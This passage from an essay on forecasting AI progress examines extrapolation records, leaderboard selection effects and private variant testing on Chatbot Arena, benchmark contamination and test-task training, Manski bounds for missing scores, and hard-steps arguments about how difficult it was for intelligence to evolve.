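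Any estimate of how much AI has increased research labour depends on how much labour matters relative to computing power for experiments, which the index cannot show. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if AI has doubled overall progress by improving algorithms, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and computing power matter equally, the speed of research grows with the square root of labour, so AI must have multiplied effective labour by 4 to 9. If labour has a weight of one-third instead of one-half, the same speed-up requires 8 to 27 times as much labour.

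### The record of extrapolation

People who simply extend trends have forecast fairly well over short periods. Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, in which 421 people forecast the results on five benchmarks at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
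| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Not all the forecasters extrapolated existing trends, and Epoch thought this was one reason they underestimated scores on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. They did much worse on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

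The Epoch index has also stayed close to its earlier trend. Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.55 units a year equals roughly 13 to 16 points a year on the public scale, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet serves as the anchor. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led with 166 by autumn 2026.

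Forecasters have had to adjust to changes in how fast time horizons grow. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. METR measured about 12 hours the following month, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The one-working-week horizon that METR reported in November is around the top of Cotra's range, though METR used a different set of tasks.

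Rejecting a curve too early is also a risk. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* included a faster-than-exponential curve on which the 80% horizon reached 4 hours by the end of that year. In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against the curve. By the end of the year, the horizon had reached only 66 minutes, with GPT-5.2. Four months later, the early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.7 hours. The curve was too high for 2025, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that growth would stay at its earlier exponential rate.

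Even accurate benchmark forecasts may mislead people about ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can grade, while real work is messier. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would shorten their horizons, but a gap this large is still a good reason not to assume that METR's horizons apply to all kinds of work.

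The good short-run record also comes from a period when inputs grew quickly. Ho and colleagues warn that slower growth in computing power could slow the trend, while AI's contribution to research could speed it up. Past accuracy is a reasonable basis for forecasting the next six months or year if inputs keep growing as before, but it does not show what would happen if that growth stopped.

Suppose spending triples every year and the horizon doubles every four months in each of two worlds. In the first, all the spending contributes to progress, and the cost of a doubling triples every year. In the second, the extra spending adds nothing, and a steady supply of ideas produces doublings at a constant cost. If spending stops growing when the horizon is one working week, then two years later the horizon is about 9 working weeks in the first world and 64 in the second.

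## Leaderboards and the selection of what is reported

The long trends mostly follow the best model at each date, which people usually find at the top of a leaderboard, a public list that ranks models by score. The model's developer first picks it from several candidates and decides which tests to run and which results to publish. The leaderboard's operators decide which models to list and for how long. Whenever these choices depend on the scores, the list is a filtered sample, and the filtering affects the top most.

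### The best of many entries

Suppose several models have the same ability, and each one's score is that ability plus random noise with a standard deviation of one point. The average score will be close to their true ability, but the highest score will be too high because the top model is the one that had the most luck.

| Entries | Expected best score, in points above the mean | Expected number of successive records |
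|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.5 |

On a new test, the winner's expected score falls back to the mean, because luck on the first test does not carry over.

The last column counts how often a new entry would take the lead, with the first entry counting as a record. If the scores are independent draws from one fixed distribution, each of the first k entries is equally likely to be the best so far, so entry k sets a record with probability 1/k. The expected number of records among 100 entries is

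1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2.

A chart of the best score to date would show about five successive records even if there were no progress. The number of records depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them does not change it.

Records of this kind soon become rare. The second hundred entries would add only 0.7 records on average, so if the lead keeps changing after hundreds of entries, either the models are improving or developers are filtering more heavily. Both may have happened on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. A Google model took the lead on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. On a list that already had 100 entries, a newcomer no better than the rest would have had less than a 1% chance of taking the lead, so luck alone is a poor explanation for these changes. Singh,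 Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, thought it unlikely that one company could top the list twice in a week unless it was testing several variants at once.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Their audit drew on about 2 million of these contests and covered 243 models from 42 providers. In a sample of live contests from January to March 2025, they found companies testing unreleased variants under anonymous names. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. A company did not have to publish every variant's score, so it could publish only the best.

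To measure this effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the operators. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with 95% intervals of roughly ±21 points, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different variants of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

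LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the intervals for the identical copies overlap and that the gap is ordinary noise. It is right about the noise, since an interval of 21 points either way implies a standard error of about 11, and two identical copies would then differ by 12 points on average. But a company that keeps only the higher of two scores benefits from this noise. With the same standard error, the highest score among 10 identical copies would be about 16 points too high, and the highest among 27 about 21.

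The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. By the arithmetic above, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points to produce the first gain and 27 to produce the second. LMArena objected that the simulation's spread was arbitrary, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

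A rough check supports the lower figure if the variants are equally good. Between evenly matched models, n votes give a rating with a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The highest rating among 50 variants would be about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. LMArena adds that this error shrinks as new votes come in. If the winner collects another 27,000 votes, the first 3,000 make up a tenth of the total, and the excess falls to about 1.4 points. The operators also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, they would mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

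Fresh votes remove only the part of a score that came from luck. If 27 variants really differ, with a standard deviation of 15 points, a company that finds the best one gains about 30 points over the average variant, and that gain remains after fresh votes. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to use the model, but it is still a problem for anyone comparing two companies' methods, because one company's score may be the best of 27 attempts and the other's may come from a single attempt.

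The winning variant may also be the one that best suits the Arena's voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. Arena and ArenaHard scores have a correlation of 98.6% across models in general, but training aimed at one test could still fail to help on the other.

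Some companies can do much more of this training than others. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) had together received less than a third. Several of the researchers disclosed that they work for Cohere, which enters models on the Arena. LMArena, which has its own interest in defending the leaderboard, says it lets any developer submit as many variants as its system can handle.

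### Choosing which results to publish

Developers can also select among tests. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed releases by six large developers between October 2025 and October 2026 and found that 39 of them reported public coding benchmarks, using 26 different benchmarks in total. Suppose a developer runs all 26 on a model that is exactly as good as its rival, with one point of noise in each comparison, and publishes the five best results. The model will appear to lead by about 1.4 points on average, even though the developer has not invented or altered any scores.

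*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that the benchmarks developers reported differed between model families and even between versions of one family, which makes models harder to compare. These differences don't prove that anyone is hiding bad results, since developers have good reason to drop a test once every model scores near the test's ceiling.

Independent testing could correct for much of this, but little is done. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different test settings could explain many of these disagreements, and 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed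 to reproduce them. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have reported lower scores on some benchmarks than the models' developers did.

Llama 4 is the most notorious case. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told an interviewer that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Stanford HAI reports that Meta disputed accusations of using specialised variants to improve its rankings. *The Benchmark Trap* also reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and kept this secret until it announced its o3 model's high score on it. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Readers of the leaderboard had no way to check whether it kept that promise, though this doesn't show that OpenAI broke it.

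However, Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant signs that developers were optimising for particular benchmarks or reporting scores strategically (p-values from 0.1 to 0.37). This makes very large distortions of the Epoch index less likely. It is weaker evidence about leaderboards in general, because the researchers deliberately favoured models that were not heavily optimised for one benchmark when they collected the data.

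### New test sets and equal preparation

Researchers worried about over-prepared models before chatbots became the focus. By 2019, they had been tuning image classifiers against the same test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of smaller images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy with five guesses per image fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. Its new error rate of 10% was about twice the 5.1% that AI Impacts used as the expert level, although the expert might also have done worse on the new images.

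The ranking hardly changed, however. On ImageNet, accuracy with a single guess followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Models that scored 70% and 80% on the old test images would score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones, so the better model's lead would grow from 10 points to 11.1. If later models had gained their lead by fitting the old test images, the lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the progress was real.

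Part of the extra difficulty came from how images were selected for the new test set. Recht's team had used noisy human judgements of how well each image matched its label. An image rated highly by a few people is often a little less clear than its rating suggests, because chance helped raise the rating, just as it helps raise the top score on a leaderboard. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the images again and corrected for this bias, which left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point accuracy drop unexplained.

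Language models bring a further danger, because their training data may contain the test questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit that found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU for Llama 2, and notes that larger models memorise more. Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the answers and gets a share a of the other questions right. Its score is

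c + (1 − c)a.

If a model would get 60% of a benchmark's questions right without contamination, and contamination lets it answer a random 20% of the questions from memory, its score rises to 68%. A chart would then show 8 points of progress that never happened. If the contaminated share is the same for every model, the better model still scores higher, though its lead shrinks by a fifth. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that contamination affects models unequally and that inflated scores need not change their order. Contamination may also leave the hardest questions as the most useful ones, since *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear in training data.

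A developer can prepare a model for a test without showing it any of the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this with 56 base models, which had not yet been trained as chatbots, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. At equal pre-training computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and by 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant.

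Two further experiments support their explanation. Giving practice material only to the older models raised their scores by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, more than the original gap between older and newer models. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear lead when models were scored by the probability they assigned to each full answer. When the same questions were presented as multiple choice with lettered options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised questions would have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

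Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how much the newer models had raised the best accuracy achieved at each level of computation. Equal preparation reduced this apparent improvement from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. In judging how difficult progress is, the computation needed for a gain matters as much as its size. Fine-tuning took very little computation compared with pre-training, so many of the points that seemed to show better models were easy to gain. A forecaster who assumed that those points reflected general ability would have overestimated how fast the underlying methods were improving.

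The result comes from comparing, at equal computation, models of up to 70 billion parameters that predate reasoning models. It doesn't show that progress since then is illusory, or that larger training runs brought no gains. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the experiment on today's leading models, because many developers keep their weights private. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not regard such preparation as cheating, and compared it to the altitude training that organisers allowed all athletes to do before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

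### Missing scores

When some models have no published score, we can still calculate what the published ones imply. Suppose 60% of models report a result, with a mean of 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the unreported models have a mean of m, the mean of all models is

0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × m.

The data don't determine m, which could be anything from 0 to 100, so the overall mean lies between 42 and 82. Econometricians call these limits Manski bounds. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) uses the same method for missing data on reviewers, filling the gaps first with the lowest possible value and then with the highest. Including more models would not narrow the range if 40% of them still reported nothing.

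| Assumption about the missing scores | Mean of all models |
|---|---|
| None | 42 to 82 |
| Their mean is at least 25 | 52 to 82 |
| Their mean is no higher than the reported mean | 42 to 70 |
| Both of the above | 52 to 70 |
| Their mean is within 20 points of the reported mean | 62 to 78 |
| They are missing at random | 70 |

A floor of 25 is reasonable for a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing earns that much, as long as the models answer and nobody has filtered the questions to defeat them. The assumption that missing scores are no higher is plausible if developers saw their results and published only the good ones. It may fail on an old test, because developers often stop reporting a test once it is too easy for the newest models, which would have scored well. A 20-point limit needs outside support, such as scores on similar tests.

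Assuming that data are missing at random gives a single number, but Manski warns that this assumption is rarely credible when nobody has controlled which data are missing. It would be credible if an independent tester had chosen the models at random, but public reports are very different from such a sample. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that organisations without technical reports are under-represented or absent from its comparison, however capable their models are.

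Some statisticians have found such wide ranges unhelpful. Manski recounts that William Cochran, who proposed a related worst-case treatment of missing survey answers with two colleagues in 1954, later judged the resulting figures too large to be useful. A range of 42 to 82 may be too wide for a decision, but the width comes from the missing 40%, and anyone who reports 70 has made an assumption about that 40%.

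When the spacing between scores means little, the median is a better quantity to estimate. Suppose scores are reported for only 60 of 100 models. If the 40 missing models are all worse, the median of the full list is about 10 places from the bottom of the reported scores. If they are all better, it is about 10 places from the top. The median for all 100 models therefore lies between roughly the 17th and 83rd percentiles of the reported scores, whatever the scale.

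### Unreleased models

Adding the missing scores could raise the maximum but never lower it. The best public result, once a fresh test has removed the effect of luck, is therefore a lower limit on what the best existing model can do. LMArena's policy is to publish results only for publicly available models, and laboratories may have better ones they have not released.

A constant delay between building and releasing a model has little effect on an estimate of the pace of progress, because it moves the whole curve later by the same amount. A changing delay distorts the estimate. If laboratories release models 8 months after finishing them at the start of a year and 2 months after at the end, the public sees 18 months of progress in 12, so progress appears 1.5 times as fast as it was. If the delay instead grows from 2 months to 8, the public sees only 6 months of progress in that year. Release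 dates and scores alone are not enough to tell whether research speed changed or secrecy did.

### Clustering at the top

In March 2026 the best models from four companies were within 22 points of one another on the Arena. Stanford HAI lists Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. A year earlier the top four had been about 97 points apart. Under the Elo formula, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of contests, and a 97-point lead about 64%.

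Companies' leaderboard scores may be close because they all face the same barrier, but shared methods could have the same effect, since researchers change jobs and read the same papers. Companies with similar budgets may also progress at similar rates, whether progress is easy or hard. Or the test may be too weak to separate the models. Suppose voters can't tell two models apart on four prompts out of five and choose at random, but on the fifth, which is harder, they prefer the better model 75% of the time. That model then wins 55% of all votes, a lead of only 35 Elo points. On the harder prompts alone, its lead would be 191 points.

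Heavy selection also makes clusters tighter. If four equally good companies each publish the score of a single variant, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of one point, their scores will span about 2 points on average. If each publishes the best of 100 variants, the scores will be higher but span less than 1 point on average, because the best of 100 scores varies less than a single score. Some of the narrowing on the Arena could therefore come from more testing before release.

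The scores are evidence against a barrier below 1,503 points. The leading US model had 1,405 points in February 2025, and over the next 13 months the top score rose by 98 points to 1,503 while the leading models' scores moved closer together. A snapshot cannot rule out a barrier just above that level.

Knowing how much input each company had used would make the gaps much more informative. Suppose that, in the level and steep worlds from the first section, one company has used 1,600 units of input since reaching a capability of 20, and another has used 800. The first company is 160 points ahead in the level world, where each point takes 5 units, but only about 9 points ahead in the steep world, where the input needed per point doubles every 10 points. A small gap despite very unequal inputs would be evidence of steep difficulty, provided the second company had not reduced the input it needed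 by copying the first.

### Uses of a ranking

A large lead that persists on fresh questions is good evidence that one model is better than another at the task being tested. Recht's new images changed the models' scores a lot but barely changed their ranking, so a ranking can be reliable even when the scores are not. A lead of 22 Arena points, however, is a weak reason to prefer a model for any particular job.

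Whether a ranking on one test carries over to another depends partly on how the models were prepared. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.52 when they tested the models without further training and 0.76 after they fine-tuned every model on practice material for each test. Ignoring ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order rose from 76% to 88% on average.

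Rankings made after equal preparation are more useful for choosing a model to adapt to a new task, while rankings of models as they are suit someone who will use one unchanged. Zhang and colleagues describe the first kind as measuring a model's potential.

Leaderboards would support stronger conclusions if they also showed the attempts that failed. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) advises operators to record how results vary across the models used in each entry and to display aggregate statistics, and Singh and colleagues want every tested variant's score to stay public. If a company disclosed that its entry was the best of 27 equally good variants, each with a standard error of 10 points, readers could subtract about 20 points from its rating or wait for enough new votes to correct it.

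## The evolution of intelligence on Earth

Apart from engineering, evolution is the only process we know of that has produced intelligence. It led from single cells to human brains in about four billion years without any foresight. Many people have concluded that engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce human-level intelligence too.

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this in 1976 by comparing intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people achieved it. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) quote Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, who reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, without a miracle, and if evolution can do that, people can probably build human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom break the argument into smaller steps.

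1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, producing human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, building human-level AI is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

They accepted the first claim and were willing to grant the fourth. The problem with the second is that we could not have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence had not evolved.

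### Observers and their planets

Shulman and Bostrom considered both the possibility that most planets with life go on to produce human-level intelligence and the possibility that only one in 10^1000 does, through extraordinary luck. In either case, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that evolution produced it. This is an observation selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to make the observation.

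The effect doesn't apply to everything that evolved. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* contrasts intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. People could have evolved on a planet without sonar, so finding it here is evidence that it is not very hard to evolve. If someone starts with even odds between sonar arising on 1% of planets like ours and on 100% of them, learning about bats should make them consider the 100% figure 100 times as likely as the 1% figure.

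Researchers disagree about how to correct for the effect. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were randomly selected from all the observers in some group, such as evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things equal. Suppose a million planets have life, and we start with even odds between two hypotheses about how many of them produce a civilisation.

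| | Intelligence is easy | Intelligence is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that produce a civilisation | 100,000 | 10 |
| Share of civilisations that find intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |
| Probability under self-sampling | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under self-indication | 99.99% | 0.01% |

Under self-sampling, the likelihood ratio is 1, so our existence is no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Under self-indication the ratio is 10,000, the same as if we naively treated Earth as a planet picked at random from the million. The first result holds only if the universe is large enough to contain observers even if intelligence is hard to evolve. If such a universe would probably have been empty, our existence is evidence against the hard hypothesis under both assumptions.

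Shulman illustrates the appeal of self-indication with a radio show that tosses a coin and phones one random number if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. Anyone who gets a call should suspect tails. However, people who don't get a call still exist and can notice that the phone hasn't rung, while a planet without intelligence has nobody to notice anything. Whether this difference matters is one of the main questions in the dispute.

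Self-indication also has odd consequences. Suppose all the other evidence made the one-in-10^1000 hypothesis a trillion trillion times as probable as the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that a believer in self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the one-in-10^1000 hypothesis is false. Such a person must also be certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, if they initially gave this any nonzero probability. Some defenders accept these results, but even they need not think that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If it usually evolved early in a planet's life, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet 4.5 billion years old.

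Fossil evidence can't settle which assumption is right, because the assumptions are rules for forming beliefs and don't differ on what happened on Earth. For people who reject self-indication, the fact that we evolved is not alone evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, so they have to look at the details of how it happened.

### Why the dates hide the difficulty

One such detail is timing. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that the path to intelligence included a few hard steps, which are transitions expected to take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares a hard step to throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen.

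Suppose a planet is habitable for a time T and n hard steps must happen in order. Once step i becomes possible, it happens at a constant rate λᵢ, so its expected waiting time is 1/λᵢ. The probability density for the steps happening at dates t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ is

λ₁λ₂…λₙ × exp(−λ₁t₁ − λ₂(t₂ − t₁) − … − λₙ(tₙ − tₙ₋₁)).

All the waiting times are much longer than T, so every term inside the exponential is close to zero and the exponential itself is close to 1. The density is therefore almost the same for every possible set of dates. The probability that all the steps happen in time is about

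λ₁λ₂…λₙ × Tⁿ/n!.

To see what successful planets look like, we divide the density by this probability, and the rates cancel. What remains is n!/Tⁿ, which contains nothing about how hard any step was. It is the density we would get by dropping n points at random on a line of length T and numbering them from left to right. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces with the same average length, T/(n + 1), so the average date of the k-th step is

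kT/(n + 1).

With four hard steps and 5 billion habitable years, the steps occur on average at 1, 2, 3 and 4 billion years, leaving a billion years after the last one.

| Expected waiting times | Planets that complete all four steps | Average dates on those planets (billions of years) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 billion years for each step | 1 in 2.4 billion | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 50 trillion years for one step, 500 billion for the others | 1 in 240 billion | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
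| 50 trillion years for each step | 1 in 240 quadrillion | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Intelligence is 100 million times as rare in the last row as in the first, but the planets where it evolves have indistinguishable histories. Even a longer fossil record with perfect dates would not let a historian tell the rows apart or, in the middle row, identify the hardest step.

The dates do give some evidence about easy steps. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, imagined people who have an hour to pick some locks by trial and error, where we hear only about those who succeed. If there is a single lock that takes six minutes on average, the people who succeed also take about six minutes on average. If the lock takes an hour on average, those who succeed within the hour average 25 minutes. The average rises to 29.5 minutes for a ten-hour lock and 30 minutes for a million-hour lock. A success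 after half an hour therefore suggests that the lock was not very easy, but it could be anywhere from fairly hard to almost impossible.

### Counting the hard steps

The time left over is better evidence of the number of steps, because its average length is T/(n + 1). Carter first assumed that Earth would stay habitable for about 10 billion years, the Sun's main-sequence lifetime. We appeared about halfway through, which suggests only one or two hard steps. Later climate studies suggested that the ageing Sun would make the planet too hot in about a billion years, and Carter raised his estimate to between four and eight steps.

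If a planet completes all n hard steps within its habitable period of length T, the chance that it completes the last one before time t is (t/T)ⁿ. Suppose intelligence took 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth and 1.1 billion habitable years remain. With seven hard steps, about a fifth of the planets that produce intelligence would do so this early. With 20 steps, about 1% would, and with hundreds, practically none. If the model is right, the timing narrows down the number of hard steps but doesn't show how difficult they are.

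Long delays between steps would lower the estimated number of hard steps. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, argues that some steps changed the planet slowly. Bacteria that release oxygen by photosynthesis appeared perhaps half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, and more than a billion years separate the first eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) from the world of large animals. If these slow changes delayed later steps by about 1.5 billion years in total, the best fit falls from four hard steps to two or three, including the appearance of humans.

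Accounting for catastrophes could raise the estimated number of steps. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extended Carter's model to include disasters that undo a step. Shulman and Bostrom explain that such disasters have less time to strike planets that complete the steps quickly, so successful planets would tend to finish earlier and Carter's original model would underestimate the number of steps.

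### Were there any hard steps?

Carter's case for hard steps starts from the observation that intelligence took about as long to evolve as Earth's habitable period lasts, within a factor of two or so, although one time depends on biology and the other mostly on the Sun. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should have appeared earlier. If it typically took about as long as the habitable period, the match would be a surprising coincidence. But if it usually takes far longer, then on the few planets where intelligence does evolve, it must do so within the habitable period, and often late in it.

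Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned this into a Bayesian calculation. One version had four transitions: the origins of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and intelligence. For each, they gave equal prior probability to every order of magnitude of expected waiting time, from about the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10^10 billion years. Taking the dates of these transitions into account lowered the probability that a planet like Earth had better than a 1% chance of producing intelligence from 18% to 0.03%.

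The dates ruled out very short waiting times but could not distinguish long times from extremely long ones, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge, so the upper end of the estimate comes from the prior. Suppose the dates have ruled out everything below 10 billion years for one transition. If the prior has an upper limit of 10^10 billion years, seven-ninths of the remaining probability is on waiting times above 1,000 billion years. With the same fossil evidence and an upper limit of 10^4 billion years, that share falls to a third.

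Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defend high limits by arguing that some transitions may have needed a rare combination of many parts. They found that, in a three-step version, the limit would have to be as low as 40 billion years for there to be even a 10% probability that Earth had better than a 10% chance. Their argument is a reasonable defence of taking extreme rarity seriously, but a good theory of how eukaryotes arose could overturn it without any new dates. Adopting self-indication would also reverse the result.

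Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. On their account, each transition came reasonably soon after the environment allowed it, and humans appeared late because Earth was unfit for us until late in its history. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need air with at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen, and Earth has reliably had that much for only about the last 9% of its history.

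An evolutionary transition is usually thought to be hard because it appears to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues argue that other origins may have left no trace. Their example is the amoeba *Paulinella*, whose ancestors acquired photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, independently of the much older event that led to plants. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that photosynthetic structures had been acquired twice. The first lineage to make a transition may also have prevented others from doing so by taking the available resources.

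Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, grants that any one transition might have happened only once the environment allowed it. He objects that the gaps between the great transitions are similar to one another and to the time Earth has left. Hard steps would explain this similarity, which would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. He also thinks that, given the apparent absence of alien civilisations, something on the path to civilisation must be very unlikely.

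The even spacing is weaker evidence for the hard-steps model than it looks, because Watson, among others, uses good spacing as a criterion for choosing which events to count as hard steps. A list of candidates will therefore tend to be well spaced whether or not the model is true. On the list that Mills and colleagues examined, the gaps average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. Gaps between random points would have an SD of about 0.7 billion, but the list has too few gaps to conclude much from the difference. The absence of any sign of alien civilizations is a separate argument that intelligence is hard to evolve, but the barrier could instead be travel between stars.

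Observations of other planets could help show whether an evolutionary step was hard, even where better dates for events on Earth cannot, because we can look at planets where no intelligent life evolved. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, almost no planet we examine should have an oxygen-rich atmosphere produced by life. If Mills and colleagues are right, such atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson warns that oxygen can also build up without life, so astronomers would need to find it together with a gas such as methane to attribute it to life.

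### Abilities that evolved more than once

Some evidence of this kind already exists on Earth. Observer selection guarantees that intelligence evolved in our own ancestors, but not that it evolved in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely simple nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Moravec emphasized such cases, and his early essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* cites experiments in which octopuses and their relatives learned rapidly.

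Birds are an even better-studied case. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a 2025 review, crows and parrots, with brains of 1 to 25 grams, match the cognitive abilities of chimpanzees, whose brains weigh around 400 grams. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 324 million years ago, and their forebrains have since developed very different structures. Shulman and Bostrom report that a crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

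A second origin is much more informative than the first. If a transition has an expected waiting time of β, the chance of at least one further occurrence during a period τ is

1 − e^(−τ/β).

The chance of a second case arising within 500 million years is 39% if the expected wait is a billion years and 0.05% if it is a trillion. A second case is therefore nearly 800 times as likely under the shorter wait, so seeing one is strong evidence for it. The first case, on the line to humans, hardly distinguishes between the two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use this reasoning to conclude that multicellular life, which arose more than 40 times, cannot be astronomically unlikely.

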